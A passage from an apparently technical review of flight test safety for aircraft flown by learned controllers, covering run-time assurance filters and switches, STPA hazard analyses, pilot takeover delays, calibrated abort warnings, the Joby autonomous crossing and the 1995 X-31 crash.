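The study has no table for the control room's decision to end a test, but the same four questions apply. The control room may fail to call a stop because the exception doesn't appear in its data. It may call one wrongly after mistaking a gap in the data for a problem with the aircraft. A late call may reach the pilots when they can no longer avoid a collision, while an early one wastes the test point. The study's entries on the lead pilot's radio calls are a useful guide to duration. A long call can distract both pilots and keep more important information off the radio, and a short one may lack the detail needed to act.

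The control room, the lead pilot and the safety pilot may each stop the test, and the safety pilot has the final say on safety of flight. The aircraft also need a coordinated way to separate.

Suppose the lead is in a turn with 30 degrees of bank and the wingman is following on the outside. The control room calls a stop, and the lead pilot rolls level, as in the Navy procedure described earlier. The network does not receive the call. If it holds the turn until the safety pilot disconnects it, the wingman accelerates toward the lead's path at 18.6 feet per second squared. Ignoring the time needed to roll, the aircraft lose about 37 feet of sideways separation in two seconds and 149 feet in four. If they started 200 feet apart, a four-second delay would remove most of that separation, even though the control room and the lead pilot both followed their instructions.

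Sharing the power to stop a test can also delay the stop if each person expects someone else to call it. A test plan could address both problems by setting the sequence in advance. Anyone who sees a danger would call a stop, the lead would hold its current turn, the safety pilot would disconnect the network and move away, and the lead would level out only after the safety pilot reports clear.

### How run-time assurance chooses a command

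The simplest form of run-time assurance, called the Simplex architecture, uses a switch. *Certified Control* (2021) cites the Boeing 777 as an example of the general idea. The 777 has a complex main controller and a secondary one, based on the older 747's control laws, that keeps the aircraft within the 747's envelope. In a wingman, the sequence would go as follows.

1. The untrusted controller, here the neural network, proposes a command.
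2. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state after that command.
3. A simpler, trusted backup controller calculates an escape. In the automatic ground-collision system that Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, the escape is a set roll and pull.
4. The switching rule passes on the network's command or substitutes the backup's.

Let *s* be the positions and motion of both aircraft, and let *C* be the safe set, containing every state that respects the limits. Let *R* be the recoverable set, containing the states from which the backup can keep the aircraft in *C* from then on. If *F(s, u)* is the predicted state after the aircraft follows command *u* for one control interval, the rule is:

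*Pass on u if F(s, u) is in R. Otherwise, use the backup command.*

The system passes on a command only if the backup controller could still keep the aircraft safe after it. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes this as checking whether safety would hold if the untrusted controller ran for one interval and the backup controller ran from then on. The safety guarantee holds only if the backup controller and the switching logic run correctly in every cycle.

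*R* is smaller than *C* because an aircraft cannot stop or turn instantly. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a rule that needs less computation. The rule shrinks *R* by the furthest the state could move in one interval and switches when the aircraft leaves this smaller set.

Finding *R* is the difficult part. Singletary and colleagues estimated it in flight by predicting the backup manoeuvre. The predicted manoeuvre had to stay within every limit for a fixed time and end in a state from which the backup could keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. Without the second requirement, the aircraft could stay safe for the whole prediction and hit something a second later. Their model treated the jet as a point and ignored wind, so the mathematical guarantee applied only approximately to the real aircraft.

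*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the backup's output during operation, so designers don't have to prove the backup safe in advance. In simulated groups of F-16s, this prevented collisions even though the neural networks occasionally produced unsafe commands. Finding *R* remains an open problem. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching still depends on how well designers describe the recoverable region. The backup intervenes needlessly if their estimate is too small and too late if it is too large.

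Have Leash would use a filter instead of a switch. The filter selects the permitted command closest to the one the network wants:

*minimise |u_desired − u|², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0*

Here *h* is the safety margin, and *α(h)* is a limit on how fast it may shrink. If *α(h)* is 0.1*h* per second, a 500-foot margin may shrink at 50 feet per second, but a 100-foot margin at only 10. The corrections are therefore gentler than a sudden switch.

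The margin has to account for speed as well as distance. In the analysts' example, a wingman exactly at the minimum distance still meets the distance limit, but it is closing too fast for any available command to prevent a collision. They want the filter to alert the pilot when it cannot find a safe command, although the pilot would have no better options by then.

### A separation example

Let *d* be the distance to the lead, *v* the closing speed, *τ* the delay before braking begins, and *a* the rate at which the wingman can reduce the closing speed. To stay at least *d_min* away, the wingman needs:

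*d ≥ d_min + vτ + v²/(2a)*

The study does not give a minimum distance. For illustration, the table uses 100 feet and a braking rate of 6 feet per second squared, or about 0.19 g. It also assumes a short delay for an automatic system and a long one for a pilot.

| Closing speed | Braking distance | Separation needed, 0.2-second delay | Separation needed, 2-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 feet per second | 8 feet | 110 feet | 128 feet |
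| 60 feet per second | 300 feet | 412 feet | 520 feet |
| 100 feet per second | 833 feet | 953 feet | 1,133 feet |

At a closing speed of 10 feet per second, a two-second delay uses more distance than braking. At higher speeds, braking uses more because braking distance grows with the square of the closing speed.

The switching rule has to look ahead. Suppose the wingman is 430 feet away and closing at 60 feet per second, with an automatic delay of 0.2 seconds. It needs 412 feet to recover, so it still has enough room. But if the network proposes holding that speed for another half-second, following the command would reduce the distance to 400 feet, which is too little. The rule therefore rejects the command and starts braking while the wingman can still recover.

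Turning away can take less distance than braking. At 400 knots, a level turn with 60 degrees of bank moves the wingman 200 feet sideways in about 2.7 seconds. With 0.2 seconds of delay and a second to roll into the turn, the wingman closes about 230 feet on the lead, compared with 312 feet for braking. This works if the lead flies straight, but it gains no sideways separation if the lead turns the same way at the same rate, so the collision protection depends partly on the lead pilot's duty to fly predictably.

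The analysts also define "soft" constraints, which shape the network's training but which the filter doesn't enforce. One limits closing speed to below 10 feet per second when the aircraft are 100 to 300 feet apart horizontally. A wingman 250 feet away and closing at 60 feet per second would violate this limit, and in this example it could no longer brake in time to maintain the 100-foot minimum. The analysts leave soft constraints to the safety pilot's discretion and require that the pilot know the filter won't prevent violations.

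### Beyond a list of broken parts

STPA covers component failures, such as a dead radio or a faulty position sensor, but also commands and feedback that are wrong in context. In one of the study's scenarios, an aircraft takes off with its clock set wrong. Suppose the lead's clock is 0.3 seconds slow, and the wingman's software uses the time on each report to project the lead's current position. At 400 knots, the software places the lead about 200 feet too far ahead, even though both aircraft's position sensors are accurate. When it calculates a separation of 412 feet, the true distance is about 210 feet, which is less than the wingman needs to brake from a closing speed of 60 feet per second. The analysts require the aircraft to set their clocks before take-off and keep them synchronised in flight.

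The analysts also found that the filter could produce an unsafe command if, for example, the wingman's angle of attack went beyond the range the filter was designed for. If the envelope monitor allowed a wider range, the network would keep flying the wingman without valid collision protection. They therefore require the filter to work throughout the range the monitor permits.

Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, give an example in which nothing breaks, but an uncrewed aircraft's software and its remote operator are working from different information. The software estimates the crosswind at the runway from the aircraft's sideways motion higher up, decides it is too strong, and abandons the landing despite low fuel. The operator has heard that the wind on the ground is acceptable and has received a landing confirmation that didn't account for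 crosswind. The operator therefore doesn't force a landing, and may request another approach that the software will also abandon.

The method is qualitative, so it doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021) tries to address this by using the effectiveness of precautions as a substitute for probability. A team with dozens of requirements still needs some other basis for deciding which matter most.

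The analysis also covers only the controllers, signals and assumptions that the analysts included. They left the displays and switches out of the main diagram to keep it simple, and omitted the agencies that manage the airspace. The analysis ends when the crew deactivates the network and filter, so it excludes the seconds after a takeover, when two aircraft may still be converging.

The analysts did not apply this analysis to the assumption that somebody will notice an exception. They could have treated "report an exception" as a command and asked why all three observers might fail to give it. One reason is that the lead pilot may not see the wingman and the control room relies on transmitted data, so the safety pilot's view is the main independent check. The safety pilot could see a stray aircraft or a badly wrong distance, but would be much less likely to notice a slow clock before the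 aircraft got close, or a software fault that had not yet affected the flight path.

### Flights and analyses since the study

Before Have Leash, Montes (2016) applied STPA to another flight test, Have Raider, in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*. Have Raider used the same F-16 to test a rejoin controller built with conventional software. The safety pilot was the main protection against a collision, and an automatic system only recorded when it would have acted.

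Bowers and Thomas took the method to a machine-learned system. In July 2023, learned agents flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet, after three STPA sessions totalling 11 days. The team treated the agent as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the surrounding safety measures could cope. A test conductor could call an abort, and a remote pilot, an autonomy operator and an automatic system could each disable the agent. The analysis found three main weaknesses:

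- Limiters restricted the size of each command but not dangerous combinations. They also kept no history, so they could allow a growing oscillation.
- The team could not easily change the altitude and speed limits that disabled the agent automatically. It could therefore test this protection only by flying at the real limits.
- The remote pilot had no direct indication of the agent's status, and "autonomy mode" did not always mean that the agent was in control.

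The last finding is a serious problem for a takeover, because a pilot who doesn't know who is flying may act too late or assume that someone else has control. Bowers and Thomas recommend an unambiguous display. They judged the safety measures effective but imperfect. The design was already fixed, so some problems needed makeshift solutions in the test procedures, and they recommend applying STPA during design instead. They report that STPA identified new hazards, but don't give a count or compare it with another method.

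*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to the Have Leash study, applies structured safety arguments to the military airworthiness criteria for a neural network with run-time assurance. It addresses how to justify such a system and provides no flight evidence.

Nobody appears to have published results from a Have Leash flight, but other tests have covered parts of its plan. One of its main goals was the first flight of a filtering form of run-time assurance on a full-scale aircraft. The Guardrails flights came close to this, but a human pilot made the inputs. Have Leash would have tested automatic separation from another aircraft first. The published X-62A work, including *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, has so far shown this only in simulation.

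## When the pilot must act: takeover delay and calibrated abort warnings

The separation example for the wingman allowed a pilot two seconds to start braking. Several things have to happen in that time. The safety pilot has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene and transfer control from the automation, and only then can the recovery begin. A takeover works if

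*T_notice + T_understand + T_decide + T_transfer + T_recover < T_limit*

where *T_limit* is the time from the start of the problem until the aircraft would cross a limit if nobody intervened. The clock starts when the problem does, even if there is nothing to notice yet.

### An uncommanded roll

Suppose the invented aircraft from the first section is in its planned turn, banked at 30 degrees, when the learned controller starts rolling it further at 15 degrees per second. The pilot must not let the bank exceed 60 degrees, so *T_limit* is two seconds. The durations below are invented. "Recover" means stopping the roll, since the bank then stops increasing.

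| Stage | Forewarned pilot | Surprised pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the roll | 0.4 s | 1.0 s |
| Understand that it isn't a gust or an intended manoeuvre | 0.2 s | 1.0 s |
| Decide to take over | 0.1 s | 0.4 s |
| Disconnect the controller | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Stop the roll | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Total | 1.3 s | 3.0 s |
| Largest bank angle | 46.5 degrees | 72 degrees |

The entire difference comes from the first three stages. A better disconnect button could save at most 0.2 seconds, which would not help the surprised pilot. Limiting the roll rate to 10 degrees per second would help more, because the same pilot would then stop the roll at 58 degrees. Without that limit, the aircraft reaches 40 degrees, where the run-time assurance monitor on the test card acts, after 0.67 seconds, before the surprised pilot has noticed anything.

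### Deliberate faults in autopilot tests

Certification tests of conventional autopilots, which involve no machine learning, reproduce this problem under controlled conditions. *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329* forbids the autopilot of a transport aircraft to cause hazardous loads or deviations from the flight path, even when it malfunctions. The rule assumes that the pilot starts to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time". The FAA's advisory circular on how to comply, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), gives numerical values for that period. The FAA amended the circular in 2016 (*AC 25.1329-1C, incl. Change 1*).

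A test has four stages.

1. The team introduces a fault that affects the aircraft as a real one would, at the most critical combination of weight, balance, flap setting, altitude, speed and power.
2. The fault develops until the recognition point, when a pilot flying without outside view could be expected to see the need for action. Movement of the control wheel alone doesn't count.
3. The pilot waits for a prescribed time while the fault continues.
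4. The pilot disconnects or overpowers the autopilot and returns the aircraft to its normal attitude, without dangerous manoeuvres or excessive force.

The 2014 text gives these delays for a hardover, a fault that quickly drives a control to its full travel.

| Phase of flight | Normal minimum time to recognition | Wait after recognition | Total before recovery starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent, holding | 1 s | 3 s | 4 s |
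| Manoeuvring | 1 s | 1 s | 2 s |
| Approach | 1 s | 1 s | 2 s |
| Final phase of landing, for example below 80 feet | 1 s | None | 1 s |

In manoeuvring flight, the bank should not exceed 60 degrees once the tester has applied these delays. The invented aircraft would fail because it would reach 60 degrees just as the pilot began to recover and 63 before the roll stopped. Its designers could limit the controller's authority or add a monitor, two of the remedies the FAA lists.

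The circular treats slow faults separately. In cruise, an aircraft may drift sideways unnoticed "for a significant period of time" unless it has an alert for excessive bank. If the bank grows by half a degree per second, an alert set at 35 degrees sounds after 70 seconds. Three more seconds of delay then add only 1.5 degrees. The pilot still has plenty of time to level the wings, but the aircraft may already have turned well off course. Without the alert, nearly all the time available for recovery could pass before the pilot notices the fault.

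For approaches without vertical guidance, the tests also help set the lowest height at which a pilot may use the autopilot. If the autopilot has no built-in protection against its own failures, the minimum is typically 50 feet above the runway or twice the height lost in the test, whichever is greater. A loss of 60 feet gives a minimum of 120 feet. The doubling leaves some margin for a pilot who reacts more slowly than the test assumed.

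Applicants do not have to demonstrate in flight any failure they project to occur less than once in ten million flight hours. This is reasonable for a conventional autopilot with well-understood parts. It would be harder to justify for a learned controller, because applicants have to identify a failure before they can estimate how often it will occur.

### A prescribed delay is not a reaction time

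The test pilot knows that a fault is coming and probably knows which one. Having done most of the understanding and deciding during the briefing, the pilot would naturally react unrealistically fast, so the test prescribes a wait before the pilot acts. The test shows whether the aircraft can tolerate a given delay. It does not show whether an ordinary pilot would act within that delay, and the FAA describes its delay figures as acceptable assumptions.

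In an earlier circular, the FAA called the three-second and one-second delays reasonable because procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times. This applied only if the count began when the pilot recognised the malfunction. The FAA then counted abnormal control movements among a pilot's first clues to a malfunction, but in the current circular it no longer accepts them on their own.

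The delay is longer in cruise because pilots are assumed to be less attentive there than on approach. A safety pilot who has watched a learned controller fly well for two hours may be less attentive still. The delays don't account for how long the pilot has been monitoring, so they don't show how quickly attention declines. They also provide little evidence about a pilot who fails to recognise the problem at all.

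A manoeuvre can surprise even an alert pilot, who may see it happen but not understand it. An FAA (2022) policy statement on crew awareness, written before the current circular, lists manoeuvres a pilot wouldn't normally expect among the known problems with autopilots. It also mentions flight manuals that don't adequately describe what the autopilot can and cannot do.

Learned agents make this worse, because a manoeuvre can surprise the crew without being unsafe, as in the Have Remy flights. A safety pilot who intervened at every surprise would ruin many test points, but waiting to see whether each odd manoeuvre made sense would use up time needed for recovery. Briefing the crew on an agent's unusual habits could shorten the time they need to understand a manoeuvre, but only for habits that somebody has already seen.

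### Recording what the pilot had to prevent

In *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, Joslin says that flight testers often record interventions informally, in a comment or a conversation at the bar. Joslin, a professor at Embry-Riddle and former FAA chief scientist, presented the scale at the same 2026 workshop as Canclini. He argued that accident classifications focus on pilot error and have no standard way to record when a pilot prevented an accident.

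His scale covers actions that counter a threat to maintain safety margins, such as interrupting an automated task. It excludes pilots correcting their own mistakes, pilots correcting each other, and interventions between pilots and air traffic control. The layout follows two scales that test pilots already use, Cooper-Harper for handling and Bedford for workload. The rater starts at the lower left of a chart and answers yes-or-no questions that lead to a whole-number rating.

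The questions first classify the condition the pilot acted to avoid as emergency, abnormal or normal. An emergency requires immediate awareness and immediate action, an abnormal condition requires immediate awareness and later action, and a normal condition requires awareness and possibly action. Each level has an odd and an even score to distinguish pilots who followed a published procedure from those who had to change it or improvise. Even if the event looks mild, an intervention goes to the top level if it occurs during take-off, departure, approach or landing, prevents a collision, or involves an unusual attitude.

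Joslin could not get proprietary flight test reports, so he tried the scale on voluntary reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the FAA. He searched for words related to automation and intervention, which found 139 reports from the 1980s to 2024, and then read them to remove irrelevant ones. One intervention that scored 5 kept the aircraft from missing the runway while the flight director indicated that it was on course. Preventing an automated overspeed outside a critical phase of flight scored 3, and correcting a speed of 270 knots where the legal limit was 250 scored 1. The interventions divided roughly evenly between the normal and emergency levels.

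The trial shows that one researcher could sort written reports this way, but not that two raters would give the same score or that a crew could use the scale reliably during a test. Nobody verifies the reports, and pilots don't report problems they never noticed.

In the AACUS flights, the safety pilot took over because TALOS had avoided a landing spot marked with sandbags. He was not countering an obvious threat, so the event might not count at all. If it did count, the landing rule would put it at the top level, the same as a narrowly avoided crash.

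Joslin suggests that the flight test engineer, or someone else who isn't flying, fill in the card when the manoeuvre happens and bring it to the debriefing. He says the scale could also apply to uncrewed aircraft. The card would be more useful for takeovers if it also recorded when the problem began, when the pilot first acted and when the aircraft was back under control. The score describes how serious the avoided condition was, so an emergency caught with ten seconds to spare can get the same score as one caught with half a second.

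### Predicting an unsafe manoeuvre

An earlier warning would give the pilot more of the time budget. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) presents a warning with a statistical limit on how often it comes too late. In the simulated tests, a pilot flew the manoeuvre by hand, so the warning was a signal to abort and no takeover was involved. The monitor learns from data, but no learned controller flies the aircraft.

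The manoeuvre is a rudder doublet, in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. Engineers use it to measure how an aircraft responds. Because they don't yet know the response, the aircraft may swing harder than expected. In the study, a flight counts as unsafe when sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g.

Members of the Air Force Test Pilot School supplied a simplified flight model. Feldman and colleagues varied its unknown parameters at random within a range and simulated doublets until they had 50 unsafe flights and a varying number of safe ones. From each unsafe flight, they took the data at 0.25 seconds before it crossed the limit, which is the deadline for the monitor's warning.

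The monitor takes the three latest readings, spaced 0.05 seconds apart. Each contains six quantities: sideslip (the angle at which air meets the aircraft from the side), roll rate, yaw rate, sideways acceleration and the positions of two controls. A linear formula, fitted to the safe flights, uses these 18 numbers to predict the six quantities 0.25 seconds ahead. The monitor then compares the prediction *y* with its stored flights:

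*s(y) = (distance from y to the nearest unsafe point)² − (distance from y to the nearest safe point)²*

A low score means the aircraft is heading for a state that resembles the unsafe flights more than the safe ones. The remaining task is to set the score below which the pilot gets an alert.

### Choosing the alert threshold

Conformal prediction, the method behind the threshold, uses the ranks of past scores without assuming a shape for their distribution. Calibration often uses flights held back from training, but Feldman and colleagues reuse the 50 unsafe flights, scoring each one against the other 49 and the safe flights. This does not weaken the guarantee, because adding a new unsafe flight to the comparison could only lower the old scores. Leaving it out therefore makes the threshold slightly too high, so the monitor alerts slightly too often.

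If *N* is the number of unsafe flights and *ε* is the share of missed warnings the team will accept, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where

*k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up*

The monitor alerts whenever the current score is at or below the threshold. It can also show the pilot a running risk value between 0 and 1, with an alert when the value reaches *ε*.

In a small invented example, nine simulated unsafe flights have scores of −9, −8, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1 and 2. The lowest scores reached during ten safe flights are −2, 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 12.

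| Accepted miss rate | *k* | Alert at or below | False alarms in the ten safe flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| 10 per cent | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 per cent | 10 | No such score, so always alert | 10 |

In the first row, a tenth unsafe flight of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The monitor misses that flight only if it ranks in the top two, so the probability of a miss is 20 per cent. Halving the accepted miss rate triples the false alarms in this example.

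The last row shows that nine flights are too few to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5 per cent. With 50 unsafe flights, the lowest miss rate that can usefully be guaranteed is about 2 per cent. Guaranteeing 1 per cent takes at least 99 unsafe flights, and 0.1 per cent takes 999. No test programme would want to collect 99 real unsafe flights, but simulation can produce them cheaply.

### What the guarantee covers

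The guarantee applies to flights that would cross the limit. If a new flight comes from the same random process as the simulated ones, the chance that the monitor has not alerted by 0.25 seconds before the crossing is at most *ε*. This is an average over possible calibration sets and aircraft, so a monitor built from one set of 50 flights may do somewhat worse. With independent scores and a target of 10 per cent, the true miss rate would typically vary by about 4 percentage points from set to set.

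It also doesn't mean that nine out of ten attempts on the same aircraft are protected. In the model, the unknown parameters are fixed for each aircraft and determine the whole manoeuvre, so if the monitor misses an aircraft, repeating an identical doublet produces the same miss.

Nothing guarantees a limit on false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 manoeuvres would be unsafe, and the monitor catches 18 of them but also alerts on 5 per cent of the safe ones. The pilot hears 67 alerts, of which 49 are false. After a few weeks of such alerts, a pilot may well start to hesitate before aborting.

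Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from ten different sets of simulations and tested it on 500 flights. On average, the share of missed warnings stayed below the chosen limit across the range of limits they tried. They report that the monitor also stayed silent during most safe flights over much of that range. They present both results as curves and give no summary percentages.

The monitor did better than versions without the prediction step and a version that watched only the current sideways acceleration. It did not beat a simpler version that predicted the sideways acceleration and set a calibrated threshold on that prediction alone. The comparison with stored flights therefore adds little when engineers can write the limit as one number. Feldman and colleagues intend the comparison for limits that are harder to express, such as those that need a long structural calculation, but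 they have not tested it on one.

A bigger practical problem is that the warning gives the pilot only 0.25 seconds. Even the forewarned pilot in the roll example needed 0.7 seconds to notice, understand and decide. An alert would shorten these stages, but the pilot would still have to perceive it and move the pedals. An automatic abort could make much better use of the time. The team could ask for a longer warning, but the rudder inputs last only two seconds, which is as long as the FAA's allowance for manoeuvring flight. A lower limit, say 0.4 g, would also give more time but cause more aborts.

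### When real flights differ from simulated ones

The ranking argument fails if the new flight doesn't come from the same population as the old ones. Suppose that in the simulated unsafe flights, sideways acceleration rises by 0.8 g per second near the limit and is 0.3 g a quarter of a second before crossing it. If the real rudder is more powerful than the simulated one and the acceleration rises twice as fast, it is only 0.1 g at that moment. The aircraft still looks safe, and the prediction formula, which was fitted to gentler responses, may also predict that it is safe.

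Even a minority of such cases can greatly increase the miss rate. If *δ* is the share of real unsafe flights that behave unlike the simulated ones, and the monitor misses all of them, the limit on the miss rate rises from *ε* to *(1 − δ)ε + δ*. With *ε* at 5 per cent and *δ* at 20 per cent, the limit is 24 per cent.

Simulated and real flights may also differ because the simulated pilot always holds the rudder for exactly one second, while a real pilot may hold it for 1.2 seconds. Gusts, sensor errors and behaviour too complicated for a linear model could cause further differences. Teams fly these tests because they don't know the aircraft's parameters well, so the assumption is weakest when the monitor would be most useful.

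The score does not reliably reveal unfamiliar flights either. If the squared distance is 100 to the nearest unsafe point and 95 to the nearest safe point, the score is 5, which would trigger no alert in the small example even though the aircraft's state resembles nothing in the simulations. The team could easily add a second alarm for large distances to both groups. They could also compare each prediction with what the aircraft actually did 0.25 seconds later, starting with small rudder inputs, and stop if the errors grew. Neither check would restore the original guarantee, but both could warn the team that it no longer applied.

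### A throttle setting that waited for the takeover

A prompt takeover can still go wrong if the pilot's controls are in the wrong position. The automation may ignore the control sticks while it flies, so a wrong stick position has no effect that would prompt anyone to correct it. When the pilot takes over, the aircraft starts responding to that position.

Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024), in *HIFuzz*, describe how this happened to their own small drone in spring 2023. The drone flies itself using a conventional program that moves between defined states such as take-off and search, although it uses AI to recognise objects during searches. The flight route crossed a geofence, and the remote pilot had not set what the drone should do there. At the boundary, the drone switched to stabilised mode, in which the throttle stick controls engine power directly. The pilot had accidentally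 left the stick just above neutral at the start of the flight. The drone climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400 feet, and flew off its route. The pilot lost track of where it was going and was slow to intervene.

The flight control software made this mistake easy. It required the throttle stick to be fully down before the motors could start, but if the stick was still there when the pilot took over, the drone would drop. The team had therefore asked pilots to move the stick to neutral during take-off. Pilots nearly always moved it but often stopped slightly off neutral, because they were supervising several drones at a busy moment.

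To look for similar problems, Chambers and colleagues varied flight modes, stick positions, wind and geofence settings in 700 simulated flights. They selected 29 cases for a person to repeat in the simulator with a real handheld controller, and judged 19 of them problematic. Five involved wrong stick positions. In one flight, switching to stabilised mode during a climb sent the simulated drone to 377 metres. In another group, the autonomous pilot did not detect that a human had intervened, so the two issued competing commands, which the team calls a "tug-of-war". One such flight ended in a crash after the human pilot pressed the switch meant to stop the motors.

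The team chose the scenarios from past incidents and used two of its own researchers as testers, so the 19 cases can't be used to estimate how often such problems occur in service. They do show that the handover of control to the pilot needs its own tests, because pressing the disconnect button at the right time isn't enough if the automation keeps flying or an old stick position takes effect.

The team rewrote the take-off routine so that the drone could start with the throttle in neutral, which removed the error-prone step. It also added alerts for a stick in any other position and confirmed the fix in a field test. Changing the routine was better than reminding the pilots again, since they already knew what to do. The system could also compare the pilot's controls with the automation's commands before the transfer and blend from one to the other if they differ. However, blending takes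 time and would be a poor choice if the automation were commanding a steep dive.

A related problem can occur in crewed aircraft when an autopilot compensates for ice on the wings so well that the pilot doesn't notice the handling getting worse. If the autopilot then disconnects, the pilot suddenly has to fly without that help and may lose control. The FAA's 2014 circular therefore calls for testing what happens when the autopilot disconnects after making large corrections for ice. It also calls for a test in which a pilot pushes against an engaged autopilot for an extended time and then disconnects it.

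### Joby's crossing without a takeover

In September 2026, Joby Aviation flew an autonomous aircraft, a converted Cessna Caravan called the J208, across the United States with a safety pilot aboard who made no control inputs. *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) gives the distance as 3,199 miles. *Joby completes autonomous coast-to-coast US flight* (Browning, 2026) quotes the company's online statement that "an autonomous aircraft has crossed the country".

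New Atlas' *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed* (2026) reports that the aircraft left Concord, California, on 7 September and arrived in North Carolina on 14 September, after stops in Arizona, Texas and South Carolina. Browning gives the departure date as 8 September. The system handled taxiing, take-off, cruise and landing, and rerouted the aircraft around bad weather. It uses cameras, radar and lidar, but these accounts do not specify which functions, if any, rely on machine learning.

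Case reports in *'First' trans-USA autonomous flight* that a pilot on the ground remained in charge, could update the flight plan and spoke to air traffic control, at times from 3,738 kilometres away. "No control inputs" therefore refers to the pilot aboard and does not cover any changes the ground pilot may have made to the route.

The crossing is good evidence that the system can handle several ordinary flights in a row, including some at airports it had not used before. It does not measure takeover performance because no takeover occurred. The lack of pilot input could mean that nothing happened that needed a pilot, that the automation handled whatever problems arose, or that an exception occurred without consequences and nobody noticed. The published accounts mention no deliberate faults that would have distinguished between these explanations.

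The safety pilot's readiness is also unknown. Case reports that Joby's system had accumulated more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours, or about two hours per flight. Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes Landmark U.S. Defense Exercise with Autonomous Flight Technology* (2025) describes the safety pilot's job on earlier flights as monitoring the system's performance. Attention is most likely to drift during long periods of successful monitoring, so the pilot could be slow to take over even if the system has a clean record.

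Joby could measure takeover delay by introducing faults in a simulator or at a safe height, without telling the safety pilot when, and recording how long each stage of the takeover lasts. The pilot would still know to expect faults. To weaken that expectation, the company could spread a few faults over many hours of otherwise normal flying, but this would make each measurement expensive.

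## Control systems acting on wrong data: the X-31 and the YFQ-42A

A safety pilot mostly watches for odd behavior from the aircraft. In January 1995, an X-31 research aircraft showed little outward sign of trouble while its computers were using a false airspeed, and then it pitched up out of control. The X-31 had a pilot aboard whose stick commands went through flight control computers, and none of the aircraft's software used machine learning.

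Rockwell and the German company MBB built two X-31s to study manoeuvres beyond the stall, the point at which a wing starts to lose lift. An international team tested them at NASA's Dryden centre in California. Like most aircraft, the X-31s measured airspeed with a pitot tube, a forward-facing tube that picks up the pressure of the oncoming air. Computers subtract the pressure of the undisturbed air and calculate speed from the difference.

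In 1993 the team replaced the heated tube with an unheated Kiel probe. According to NASA, the navigation unit had been calculating large, fictitious sideslip values at steep angles to the airflow, and the new probe helped to solve this. Joyce (2014) explains in *Flying beyond the stall* that the engineers did not want to wait for a heated version, and that many test aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base fly without one because the air is so dry. Their work order disabled the heater's circuit breaker, but nobody relabelled the "Pitot heat" switch in the cockpit.

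### The flight of 19 January 1995

The accident flight was the aircraft's third that day and the last the programme had planned for it. The team rated it low risk. The pilot, Karl-Heinz Lang, was to make small control inputs so that engineers could measure the aircraft's response. They wanted an altitude of 28,000 feet, but there was cloud below that height and mission rules prohibited flight in cloud, so they accepted any altitude above 20,000 feet.

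Joyce gives clock times only for the start of the flight. The last time in the table is calculated from the flight's length of 43 minutes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:46 | Lang takes off, followed by an F/A-18 chase aircraft, whose pilot observes the test from nearby |
| 13:50 | He begins the test points, between 20,000 and 24,000 feet |
| Later | He sees uneven cloud at about 23,000 feet, switches on the probe heater and asks the test conductor to remind him to turn it off |
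| Next | An engineer says on the control room's internal channel that the heater is not connected; nobody tells Lang yet |
| Next | Lang reads out 207 knots at an angle of attack of 20 degrees and continues with the test point |
| Next | He starts a device that moves the control surfaces automatically; it does nothing, because it is locked out above 200 knots |
| Next | Fuel reaches the level for going home; Lang and the control room begin the landing checklist |
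| 2 seconds before the warning | The test conductor has just said the heater may not be connected, and Lang replies sarcastically |
| Warning | A tone sounds and the aircraft pitches up; Lang pushes the stick fully forward |
| 10 seconds after the warning | With the nose 20 degrees past vertical, Lang ejects |
| About 14:29 | The flight ends |

Check-Six, an enthusiasts' website, puts the ejection at 18,000 feet. Lang's small parachute lowered him at about 28 feet per second, the speed at which someone lands after jumping from a 12-foot wall, and he was hurt on landing. As the empty aircraft fell, the ice melted, the airspeed reading recovered, and the aircraft steadied before it hit the ground and was destroyed.

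The first false reading was too high and the later ones were too low. Joyce does not explain the reversal, but ice sealing the tube could have caused it by trapping the pressure inside. If the aircraft then slows down, the reading stays at the old, higher speed. If it descends, the outside pressure rises towards the trapped pressure, the difference shrinks, and the reading falls. A completely sealed tube that showed 207 knots near 20,000 feet would show 100 knots after a descent of about 2,800 feet and 48 knots after about 3,500. Joyce reports that the calculated speed varied between 48 and 100 knots just before the loss of control, when the correct figure was about 170.

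The flight control computers used this number to set their gains, which determine how far a control surface moves to correct a given error. A surface produces force roughly in proportion to the square of the airspeed, so it has to move further in slow flight. As a rough example, gains set for 100 knots make corrections 2.9 times too large at 170 knots (170² ÷ 100²). A one-degree error in one direction then becomes 1.9 degrees in the other, then 3.6, then 6.9. The real gains also depended on altitude and angle of attack, but excessive corrections made the X-31 diverge in the same way.

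### Who knew what

| Person | Probe and heater | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Lang | Briefed early on that the new probe had no heat, but acted as if the heater worked; heard otherwise seconds before the warning | Read out the mismatch himself and carried on |
| Systems engineer | Knew the heater was not connected | Not recorded |
| Test conductor | Doubted the engineer, then passed the information on late, as a possibility | Received Lang's reading over the intercom; no reply recorded |
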